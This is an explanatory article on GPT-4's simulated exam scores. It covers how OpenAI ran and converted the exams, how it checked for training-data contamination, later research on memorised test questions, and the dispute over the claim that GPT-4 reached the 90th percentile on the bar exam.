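# GPT-4's simulated exam results: the scores, the dispute over them and their influence

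## What exams did GPT-4 take, and how were they scored?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to a prompt. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 and published its scores on exams written for people. These included the licensing exam for lawyers used in most US states, university admission tests, high-school subject exams, science and programming contests, and theory papers for sommeliers. The result that drew the most attention was on a simulated bar exam. Fortune's *OpenAI releases GPT-4* (2023) relayed OpenAI's result, which placed GPT-4 in the top 10% of test-takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%. Researchers have since disputed that figure and what can be inferred about a machine from an exam score.

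During pre-training, GPT-4 learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of public and licensed text, nearly all of it from before September 2021. OpenAI then tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards answers people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed almost nothing else about how the company made the model. It withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. Fourteen months later, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in a university index of how open AI developers are, still listed the size of the data as undisclosed. Outsiders had little to judge the model by except test scores and their own use of it.

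### Why exams were the yardstick

AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. By 2020, benchmarks were quickly becoming too easy. The best models beat the human scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, within a year of its release in 2018, and they beat those on its harder successor about as quickly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) instead introduced a benchmark, usually called MMLU, based on material that people have to study. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the GRE, the admission test for US graduate schools, and for the US medical licensing exam.

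MMLU questions offer four options, so random guessing averages 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, using 95th-percentile scores from real test-takers where available and educated guesses elsewhere. Two and a half years later, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4.

MMLU used exam questions but did not reproduce whole exams. Researchers gave whole exams to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT after its release, in the winter of 2022–23. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (2023), Choi, Hickman and two other law professors tested it on four real exams at the University of Minnesota. They marked its 95 multiple-choice answers and 12 essays blind, as part of their usual grading, and it averaged a C+, a low pass. It had earned a B or B- on a Wharton business school exam, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT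 Gets C+ Grade On Four Minnesota Law School Exams* (2023). *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) found that it scored at or near the passing threshold on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam.

OpenAI also had a private reason to care about exams. In 2022 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged the company to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam without specific training for it. AP exams test high school students on university-level material, and Gates thought that biology required critical thinking. According to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*, Gates expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months. The model answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert gave its open-ended answers top marks. In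 *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates called this one of only two technology demonstrations in his lifetime that he considered revolutionary, along with the graphical user interface in 1980.

### The results

OpenAI's table has 34 rows. The selection below includes strong and weak results, and the percentiles are OpenAI's estimates. A percentile is the share of a group of test-takers who scored below a given result, so the same result can have a different percentile when the group changes.

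| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 710 of 800 (about 93rd) | 670 of 800 (about 87th) |
| SAT Math | 700 of 800 (about 89th) | 590 of 800 (about 70th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 163 of 170 (about 80th) | 147 of 170 (about 25th) |
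| GRE Verbal | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| US biology olympiad (USABO) semifinal, 2020 | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) |
| AP Biology | 5 of 5 (85th–100th) | 4 of 5 (62nd–85th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) |
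| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 392 (below 5th) | rating 260 (below 5th) |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 77% | 46% |

GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, the GRE's quantitative section and the biology olympiad, but no higher on GRE Writing or AP English Literature. The essays mostly account for the literature result. OpenAI recorded 73% on the multiple-choice questions and 39% of the available marks on the written ones. The difficulty seems to have been literary analysis rather than writing in general, since the same model earned 95% of the written marks in AP US History and all of them in AP Art History.

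GPT-4 scored 30 points, or five right answers, on the AMC 10, a contest for students in tenth grade and below. That is less than a student would get for leaving every question blank. The contest has 25 questions, and each earns 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer, so a blank exam scores 25 × 1.5 = 37.5, more than either model did. Guessing at random among the five options on each question also averages 30. GPT-4 did better on the AMC 12, the version for older students, with ten right answers and 60 points.

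GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 is an average of very uneven results. Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and rates entrants on a chess-style scale. OpenAI tested each model on ten recent contests of roughly six problems, with ten attempts allowed per problem. It simulated every contest 100 times and adjusted the rating after each round until it settled. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which gives a rating of 0. GPT-4's best contest produced a rating of around 1300.

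### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used the most recent publicly available official papers, or practice tests from 2022–23 study guides that it bought. Outside collaborators ran the bar exam. OpenAI states that it did no specific training for any of the exams, but it found that some of the questions had appeared in the training data. It therefore calculated scores with and without those questions and reported the lower one.

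For the multiple-choice exams, OpenAI developed its prompts on one paper, then ran the model once on a separate, held-out paper for the final score. The wording of a prompt can change a model's answers, so repeatedly adjusting it on the exam itself would inflate the score. However, OpenAI had no practice paper for the biology olympiad or for a set of medical self-assessment questions, so it reused the method it had worked out on AP Biology. It also ran the two AMC papers a second time after discovering a bug that had cut the model's answers short.

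OpenAI gave GPT-4 each multiple-choice question in a few-shot prompt, which shows some worked examples before the question to be answered. The sample prompt OpenAI published for AP Art History has five solved problems, each with its options, a paragraph of explanation and the correct letter. The new question follows, and the model has to write an explanation before choosing a letter. The original MMLU tests of GPT-3 also used up to five solved questions, but without explanations, and took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

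OpenAI sampled the explanations at a low "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. For most exams, it took the answer directly from the explanation. For several others, and for all the GPT-3.5 runs, the model generated the letter in a separate step. OpenAI noticed this mismatch in its code only after the evaluation and judged the effect to be minimal.

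For free-response questions, which candidates answer in their own words, the model produced one answer each at a higher temperature. OpenAI did not test alternative prompts because human marking took too long. For exams that reward good writing, such as AP English and the GRE, it hired one or two contractors experienced in grading those essays. It also put a high-scoring sample GRE essay in the prompt to keep the model from replying too tersely. For the other free-response questions, OpenAI marked the technical content against the official guidelines. In describing its method, OpenAI does not mention blind marking of the kind the Minnesota professors used, so a grader's expectations could have raised or lowered the essay marks.

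GPT-4 could take images as input, and OpenAI embedded the pictures from multiple-choice exams in the prompt. For free-response questions and the biology olympiad, OpenAI transcribed the diagrams into words as objectively as possible, so the model did not have to interpret the images itself. GPT-3.5 and a text-only run of GPT-4 received only a tag with a meaningless filename in place of each multiple-choice picture. On AP Statistics, a common failure was to reply that there was no graph and so no way to determine the answer.

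The scores in OpenAI's main GPT-4 column came from the image runs, but the public could not use image input on launch day. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch announcement, described it as a research preview. The text-only scores are a better guide to what customers received. Most are the same or close. The LSAT score drops from 163 to 161, and GRE Quantitative from 163 to 157, or from about the 80th percentile to the 62nd.

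The results came from more than one version of GPT-4. OpenAI used a snapshot of the model from 1 March 2023 for most multiple-choice questions and an unfinished one from 23 February for free-response questions. The biology olympiad score came from a snapshot of 16 December 2022. An overall AP score can therefore combine results from two slightly different models. It also comes from a single run, so the table doesn't show how much the score would have changed on a second attempt.

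### From raw marks to percentiles

Most large exams use scaled scores, which are raw marks converted to a fixed scale so that candidates from different sittings can be compared. OpenAI had to do these conversions itself, using what it called the "best available approximations" of the real methods. It converted SAT marks with a chart from an official sample test and AP marks with score calculators from a public study website.

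The GRE conversion is easy to follow. OpenAI multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130. GPT-4 answered 33 of 40 quantitative questions correctly, or 82.5%:

0.825 × 40 + 130 = 33 + 130 = 163

Under this formula each question is worth one point, so a difference of six questions between the image run and the text-only run accounts for the whole fall of 18 percentile places. Near the top of the scale, the same number of questions changes a candidate's percentile much less. On GRE Verbal, GPT-4 scored four points higher with images than without, and its percentile rose from about 96th to 99th.

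Finally, OpenAI converted each score to a percentile among human candidates, using the latest published score distributions. The biology olympiad semifinal is so hard that GPT-4 placed above nearly everyone who took it with only 58% of the available points. The 2022 distributions for the AMC contests were not yet out, so OpenAI used two from November 2021 and reported the widest percentile range they allowed.

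AP results are hard to convert to exact percentiles because the exams have only five grades and many students share each one. GPT-4 got the top grade, 5, in AP Biology. About 15% of candidates get a 5, so the grade covers the 85th to the 100th percentile. OpenAI made the conservative choice to plot the bottom of each range in its chart of the results, so GPT-4 appears at the 85th percentile in AP Biology even though it answered 58 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly.

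The same grade can also correspond to different percentiles in different subjects. GPT-4 received a 4 in both AP Chemistry and AP Calculus BC. This put it between the 71st and 88th percentiles in chemistry, but between the 43rd and 59th in calculus, because about 41% of the calculus candidates earned a 5. A chart of percentiles from many exams compares GPT-4 with a different group of test-takers for each exam.

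### What tuning on human feedback changed

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages, so it could check which stage the exam results depended on. It ran the multiple-choice questions on the base model, which was trained only to predict text, and on the version tuned with human feedback. It found an average score across the exams of 73.7% before tuning and 74.0% after.

The averages were nearly tied, but scores on some single exams differed considerably. The tuned model scored higher on GRE Quantitative (67.5% against 57.5%) and on a chemistry olympiad paper (63.3% against 51.7%), but lower on AP Microeconomics (76.7% against 90.0%). The microeconomics paper had 30 questions, so the gap was four answers, and chance could explain a good part of such differences. The tuned model's figures here match its text-only runs, which is why its GRE result is below the 82.5% in the worked example.

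OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training. In the launch announcement, it went further, saying that tuning does not improve exam performance and, without active effort, makes it worse. According to OpenAI, tuning provides control, since the base model needs careful prompting to answer a question at all. OpenAI compared the base and tuned models only on multiple-choice questions, not on essays, where a model that follows instructions has an obvious advantage over one that merely continues a text.

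OpenAI's announcement claimed "human-level performance" on professional and academic benchmarks, but the same sentence described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". OpenAI did not present the scores as proof that the model could do the work of a lawyer or a doctor. GPT-4 still invented facts, and OpenAI acknowledged that it made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence in so many subjects. The company advised great care in high-stakes uses, such as having a person review the output or not using the model at all.

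## Had GPT-4 seen the exam questions before?

An exam is meant to show how a candidate would handle questions beyond those on the paper, which it cannot do if the candidate has seen the paper in advance. Human candidates practise on past papers too, but then they sit a new one. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, where old exam papers and their answers are easy to find. When test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. Contamination makes a score harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the model memorised the answers, because a model can retain little of a question it was trained on.

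OpenAI could have removed the exam questions from the training data before training GPT-4. Removing them afterwards would have meant retraining the model, which *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a critique in the newsletter The Kaitchup, describes as obviously too costly. OpenAI instead looked for exam questions that the model had probably seen and removed them from the exams.

### How the check worked

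OpenAI first removed everything except letters and digits from the exam questions and the pre-training data. It then drew three random strings of 50 characters from each question, or used the whole question if it was shorter. If any of these strings occurred in the training data, OpenAI flagged the question as contaminated. It rescored each exam without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

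This method always catches a complete word-for-word copy, but catching a partial copy depends on luck. Suppose that a question has 1,000 characters and shares one 300-character passage with a training document. The question contains 951 different windows of 50 characters, and 251 of them lie entirely inside the shared passage. Each draw therefore misses the passage with a probability of 700/951, and the chance that at least one of three draws finds it is:

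1 − (700/951)³ ≈ 0.60

The chance of finding the passage falls as questions get longer. The Kaitchup estimated that a bar exam question may contain 1,500 such windows, in which case three draws would find the same passage only about 42% of the time.

The check misses a reworded question if no run of 50 characters is left unchanged. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the method "brittle" and said that it would miss a problem with different names and numbers. A few changes are enough to hide a short problem, but their claim is too strong for a long question with one altered number, because most of its 50-character runs would still match. They preferred methods that compare texts by meaning, but conceded that there is no objective answer to how similar is too similar.

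OpenAI acknowledged that the check could miss a match if the wording differed slightly, and that it could also flag questions wrongly. The check compared only the question or its accompanying text, never the answer, and sometimes left out the multiple-choice options. OpenAI did not check the human-feedback data used to tune the model, but thought this dataset was unlikely to contain any particular exam question because it was much smaller than the pre-training data.

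OpenAI may, for example, have wrongly flagged the AP English essay questions. It took them from the 2022 exams, after GPT-4's training cut-off of September 2021, yet it flagged every essay question in both AP English exams. The training data did include a small amount of later text, but AP English questions often quote published passages and repeat standard instructions, so the matches may have come from older documents that did not contain the questions.

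### How much of each exam OpenAI flagged

The table gives results for the version of GPT-4 that could see images.

| Exam | Share flagged | Score on all questions | Score without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 | 700 |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | 169 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| AP World History | 47% | 4 | 4 |
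| AP US History | 73% | 5 | 5 |
| AP English Language | 79% | 2 | none |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 2 | none |
| GRE Writing | 100% | 4 | none |

The Kaitchup added up the questions in all the exams and found that OpenAI had flagged 13.2% of them. That figure is slightly off because OpenAI's table lists the bar exam's 400 points and the biology olympiad's 150 points as if they were numbers of questions. Without those two exams, the share is about 15%.

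OpenAI flagged all the essay questions in the three writing-heavy exams at the bottom of the table, so it could not give a score that excluded flagged questions. GPT-4's published results on these exams are therefore not corrected for contamination. They were also among its weaker results, so any help from the training data was not enough to produce high scores.

Reporting the lower score made little difference. In the image runs, it changed only the SAT Math score, from 710 to 700. In the text-only runs, it also lowered the AP World History grade from 5 to 4 and the GRE Verbal score by one point. On the LSAT, removing the flagged questions would have raised GPT-4 from about the 88th percentile to the 97th, so OpenAI kept the original score. The Kaitchup objected that the higher figure means little because no human candidate has taken an LSAT with 39% of its questions missing.

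### Did the flagged questions raise the scores?

OpenAI concluded that contamination had "very little effect" on the results. It published GPT-4's marks on flagged and unflagged questions separately, so readers can compare them.

On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 51 of the 61 unflagged questions correctly (83.6%) but only 25 of the 39 flagged ones (64.1%). Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern. On the AP English Literature multiple-choice section, GPT-4 scored higher on flagged questions (75.6%) than on unflagged ones (60.0%), but only ten questions were unflagged, so a single answer changes the unflagged score by ten percentage points.

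Neither gap isolates the effect of memorisation, because the flagged questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. LSAT reading questions, for example, come in groups that share a passage, so the check could have flagged some types of question more often than others. A better test, which OpenAI did not publish, would have compared GPT-4 with a similar model that had not trained on the flagged questions, or adjusted for how often human candidates answer each question correctly.

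OpenAI's table also has a column headed "degradation", which is easy to misread. The caption describes it as the score on unflagged questions minus the score on flagged ones. For the LSAT, that would be 83.61 − 64.10, or 19.51 percentage points. The column actually gives the relative change from the full score to the clean score:

(83.61 − 76.00) / 76.00 = +10.01%

A positive number therefore means that GPT-4 did better once OpenAI removed the flagged questions. When few questions are flagged, the calculation also makes a large gap between GPT-4's scores on the flagged questions and on the rest look small. On the AP Macroeconomics multiple-choice section, GPT-4 got all four flagged questions right and 19 of the other 26, a gap of 27 percentage points, but the column shows a change of only −4.68%.

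OpenAI described the changes as generally small and about as often positive as negative. The counts support this, with the score falling in 17 exam sections and rising in 15. Three of the four changes larger than 10% were falls, but those sections had few unflagged questions. If word-for-word copies had given GPT-4 a large advantage across the exams, the falls should have clearly outnumbered the rises. This reasoning doesn't extend to reworded copies, because the check would have left them among the unflagged questions.

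The same applies to the bar exam, where OpenAI flagged nothing. If ten bar questions had each shared a 300-character passage with the training data, the chance of missing all ten would be only about 0.4%, even with 1,500 windows per question. Extensive verbatim copying is therefore unlikely, but the result doesn't rule out paraphrases, whose risk depends partly on when the exam papers were published.

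### Programming problems from before and after the cut-off

The clearest evidence that GPT-4 had memorised test material came from Horace He, a machine-learning engineer outside OpenAI. In March 2023, he tested the model on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, the programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If it had been equally likely to solve any of the twenty problems, the chance that the ten it solved would all be the old ones would be 1 in 184,756.

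Recent problems might have been harder despite their easy rating, so a test close to the cut-off is more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor reported one in AI Snake Oil, using easy Codeforces problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. The difficulty is unlikely to have jumped within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. The model had no internet access, so it must have retained this from training.

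Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, extended the comparison to 8,116 Codeforces problems. They counted how often each problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub and tested whether that count predicted GPT-4's success after allowing for difficulty. For problems from before the cut-off, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count went with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program would pass a test. They found no relationship for newer problems. If popular problems were simply easier in ways the difficulty ratings missed, popularity should have predicted success on the newer ones too.

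The effect was small on Codeforces but much larger, at 47.8%, on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program to compute a number. Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for only the number, and it got none of the 72 newer puzzles right. They also found that GPT-4 succeeded less often on harder Codeforces problems, both before and after the cut-off, which suggests that memorisation did not explain all of its performance.

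The experiments show how misleading a Codeforces score on older problems could have been. They do not show that OpenAI's published score was too high, because OpenAI had used recent contests, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, and GPT-4 did poorly on them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that the other exams had the same weakness as the older problems, but they could not repeat the experiment because they knew of no clean way to sort those exams' questions by date.

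The effect may be smaller on the other exams, because Codeforces solutions circulate as complete programs that a model can reproduce, whereas an exam question may appear online without its answer. But Narayanan told VentureBeat that even if the training data lacked the exact text of a test question, it would contain something very close. He thought this made it unclear how much of a good result came from memory rather than reasoning.

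A model that fails when a question is changed slightly may be relying on memory. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, failed in this way on a question from a business school exam. GPT-4 seems to have done better, at least in this case. A reader of AI Snake Oil tried Mitchell's prompt on it several times and reported a correct answer each time.

### Reworded questions and newly written tests

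Later research confirmed that text matching misses most reworded material. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test problem but teach a model how to solve it. They then ran several developers' checks on these duplicates. GPT-4's 50-character method caught 6.52% of those for Codeforces and 0.27% of those for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. All the methods together caught 10.87% and 0.57%.

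These rates need careful interpretation. About 63% of the Codeforces duplicates were different problems that needed the same algorithm, which few people would call copies of the test question. Olmo's developers had also already filtered the data by text matching, which had probably removed the most obvious copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much such duplicates help. They trained three small models on 10,000 examples, including four reworded versions of each of 125 murder-mystery puzzles from a reasoning benchmark. These models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the benchmark's other 125 puzzles than models trained on clean data. If training on some of an exam's questions also improves answers to the rest, GPT-4's score on the unflagged questions is inflated too, and OpenAI's comparison of flagged and unflagged questions understates the effect of contamination.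 However, the experiment used much smaller models than GPT-4, and reworded copies gave little or no such benefit on a set of logic puzzles.

Text matching is still the usual way to check for test questions in training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes searching all the training data for runs of eight tokens shared with any of 208 benchmarks. It acknowledges that this method cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), deleting the original questions can also leave behind fragments of solutions and online discussions that point a model to the answer.

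Comparing results before and after a cut-off date avoids having to search the training data. *Perish or Flourish* (2026) made this comparison for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, in four programming languages. Its success rate fell from 52.0% before the cut-off to 32.8% after it in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. The rate stayed low and steady in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. That pattern fits memorisation, although low scores also have less room to fall.

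OpenAI itself has become more cautious about public tests. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a popular benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash recited the wording and the exact code change when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, though it notes that these require a lot of resources. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2023 that private tests also make results harder for outsiders to examine, and recommended public tests with new questions released in stages.

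## Did GPT-4 outscore nine in ten bar exam candidates, as headlines said?

OpenAI put the bar exam result in the first paragraph of its launch announcement, and many journalists led with it. On 15 March 2023, the day after the launch, Karen Sloan of Reuters wrote that AI could now outperform most law school graduates on the exam. LawNext (2023), a legal technology site, placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of test-takers. On 16 March, the ABA Journal published *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Semafor gave a fuller picture in *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* (Capelouto, 2023), which reported the bar percentile alongside the weak results in AP English, GRE Writing and hard programming problems.

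Sean Silverman, a bar exam tutor, told Sloan that the exam drew so much attention because people know how difficult it is. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), responded that lawyers gain skills from education and experience that "AI cannot currently match".

### How the researchers ran the exam

Four outside researchers tested GPT-4 on the bar exam: the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, and Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of the legal technology company Casetext. A few months earlier, Katz and Bommarito had tested GPT-3.5 on a practice paper for the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), the 200-question multiple-choice half of the UBE. For *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022), they ran 107 simulated exams with different prompts and settings. The model did best when asked to rank its top three answers. Its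 highest score was 50.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing and an average of 68% for students. The right answer was among its first two choices 71% of the time, and Katz and Bommarito predicted that a language model would soon pass this half of the exam.

In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, first released as a draft in March 2023, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 averaged 75.7% on a newer MBE practice paper, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored above the average student in five of the seven subjects and below the average student in constitutional law and torts. Its best result was 88.1%, in contracts.

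The written half of the UBE has six essay questions and two practical tasks, in which candidates draft a legal document from a file of supplied material. The researchers gave GPT-4 one part of each question at a time and lightly reworded the essay questions into complete sentences. It averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks. Most states treat a 4 as a pass. Its essay marks ranged from 5.0 in evidence to 3.5 in civil procedure. Among other errors, it misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a part of property law that many law students find very hard.

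The multiple-choice questions, essays and practical tasks together gave a total out of 400:

157 + 84 + 56 = 297

The researchers used GPT-4's average MBE result here. With the best prompt and settings, the total would have been at least 298, the figure OpenAI published.

The written questions came from the July 2022 exam, ten months after GPT-4's training cut-off. The MBE questions may be older than the cut-off, because they came from a practice exam that the NCBE announced in 2021 and assembled from questions used in earlier sittings. The NCBE sells the practice exam, which makes free copies online less likely, and OpenAI's contamination check flagged none of the bar exam material.

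Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, marked the written answers. Casetext had a commercial interest in the results because its legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4, as LawNext reported at the time. Thomson Reuters bought the company for $650 million in August 2023, according to e-Discovery Team's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025). The authors listed their Casetext affiliations on the paper. The conflict of interest matters little for the multiple-choice questions, which a computer marked against an answer key. It matters more for the essays, because those marks depended on the authors' judgement.

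### Where the 90th percentile came from

The NCBE does not publish the distribution of UBE scores, and states rarely do. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a Harvard law degree, checked the sources OpenAI listed for its percentiles and found nothing in them about the UBE. His paper *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) concluded that the figure most likely came from a footnote in the 2023 draft, where Katz and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from a recent exam.

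The chart came from Illinois's February 2019 bar exam, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). Illinois published such charts until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. Its earlier exam was similar enough to the UBE for candidates elsewhere to use the charts as a rough guide.

The choice of month matters more than the choice of state. States hold the exam in February and July, and many of the February candidates failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking the exam. Repeat candidates do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. On the charts Martínez used, the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July.

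GPT-4's score of 298 is just below the 90th percentile on the February chart but at about the 68th on the July 2018 chart. GPT-4 would have needed 320 points to reach the 90th percentile in July.

OpenAI's percentile for GPT-3.5, about the 10th, also looks too high. Martínez put the model at the 2nd percentile among February candidates and the 1st among July candidates. Against the July group, GPT-4 still ranked about 67 percentile places above GPT-3.5.

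### How GPT-4 compares with other groups

Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time candidates and among people who passed. The table gives his estimates for the whole exam and for each half.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
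| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's multiple-choice results come much closer to the headline. Writing in the bar examiners' magazine in 2023, Andreas Oranje attributed the 90th percentile to the multiple-choice section (the MBE) alone. He was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not got a perfect score.

The July figures still include people retaking the exam, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally. Martínez used a statistical model to remove them. First-timers average 143.8 points on the MBE, according to the NCBE. Examiners scale the written half to match the MBE, so he assumed the same average for both and got a mean total of 287.6. He then used New York's pass mark and pass rate to calculate the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. His percentiles imply that it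 was about 35 points.

If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), GPT-4's 298 is 0.30 standard deviations above the mean:

(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile of first-timers. The most common pass mark, 270, is 0.50 standard deviations below the mean, and about 31% of first-timers score less than that. The people who passed are the remaining 69%, and the share of them below 298 is:

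(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

This agrees with the 45th percentile in Martínez's table of results. In his abstract he gives the 48th instead, which matches his estimate for a score of 300.

In Martínez's figures, the total scores spread almost exactly twice as widely as the scores on each half of the exam, which would happen only if every candidate did equally well on both halves. This weakness in the model has little effect on the overall percentiles. If the correlation between the halves were 0.7, for instance, the standard deviation of the totals would be about 32, and GPT-4 would be at the 63rd percentile of first-timers and the 47th of those who passed.

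The 15th-percentile estimate for the written half is less certain. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as if they had all failed, though some passed because they did well on the multiple-choice questions. He acknowledged that the assumption was implausible but expected the errors on the two halves to balance out. They may not, because the people he wrongly removed all scored lower than GPT-4 on the written half. If scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7, GPT-4's written score would be at about the 20th percentile of those who passed, which is still weak.

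Forbes ran the headline "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar" on launch day, but GPT-4 beat roughly two in three people trying to pass in July. Among those who went on to qualify, it ranked slightly below the middle. Even that ranking may be weak evidence of how it compares with lawyers, because candidates gain almost nothing professionally by scoring above the pass mark and so have less reason to aim for a very high score than they do on the LSAT.

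### Katz and Bommarito's reply

When Martínez released his analysis in May 2023, Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called the figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which they thought had harmed law students' learning.

Neither reason justifies using February candidates. The July 2018 chart also predates the pandemic, and it gives the 68th percentile. As for the essays, GPT-4 would have needed 22 more points to reach the 90th percentile in July. To gain them all on the written half, it would have had to average about 4.9 out of 6 there instead of 4.2.

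Katz and Bommarito also said they would correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper, which appeared in April 2024. In its main text, Katz and colleagues give no percentile for the exam as a whole and refer only to GPT-4's "high MBE percentile". They list Martínez's analysis among their references.

### Was the score itself right?

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times with the same official questions, using two prompts and five temperature settings. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. Neither the temperature nor the choice between the two prompts made a significant difference.

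Larger changes to the prompt did affect the score. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when Martínez just asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he used a few-shot prompt with explained answers. These results scale to about 150 and 164 points, compared with 158 in OpenAI's version. With the same written score, GPT-4's total would be 290 with the plain prompt and 304 with the better one, or roughly the 59th and 75th percentiles on the July chart. Better prompting would therefore have helped, but not enough to put GPT-4 in the top tenth.

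The written score is harder to check. Martínez pointed out several differences between the researchers' marking and the official procedure. Official graders receive detailed guidance on what each answer should contain. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with good answers by real candidates, which Maryland's examiners had published without marks. Official graders also train for the task and first mark a shared set of 30 essays blind to make sure they apply the same standard. The two authors who marked GPT-4's answers reported no such training, and they knew which answers came from GPT-4.

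Katz and colleagues asked other people to check some of the marks. They described giving these reviewers "blinded samples" in the 2023 draft, but "selected samples" in the published paper. The reviewers' marks were equal to or higher than the original ones. In the published version, Katz and colleagues added that they could not reproduce the official process and had tried to mark somewhat conservatively.

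Converting the written marks to points adds further uncertainty. The researchers' figures match a simple proportion, in which an average of 4.2 out of 6 becomes 140 out of 200. Bar examiners instead adjust written scores to the spread of MBE scores, so the same average could be worth more or less than 140 points, depending on how other candidates performed.

Small errors in the written score would change the percentile considerably. According to Martínez, nine fewer points would lower GPT-4 from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates on the written half. He also found it suspicious that GPT-4 had improved so much on bar essays when it had not improved on AP English or GRE Writing. That comparison is weak evidence, because GPT-4 did very well on the written parts of AP US History, which resemble bar essays more closely than literary criticism does.

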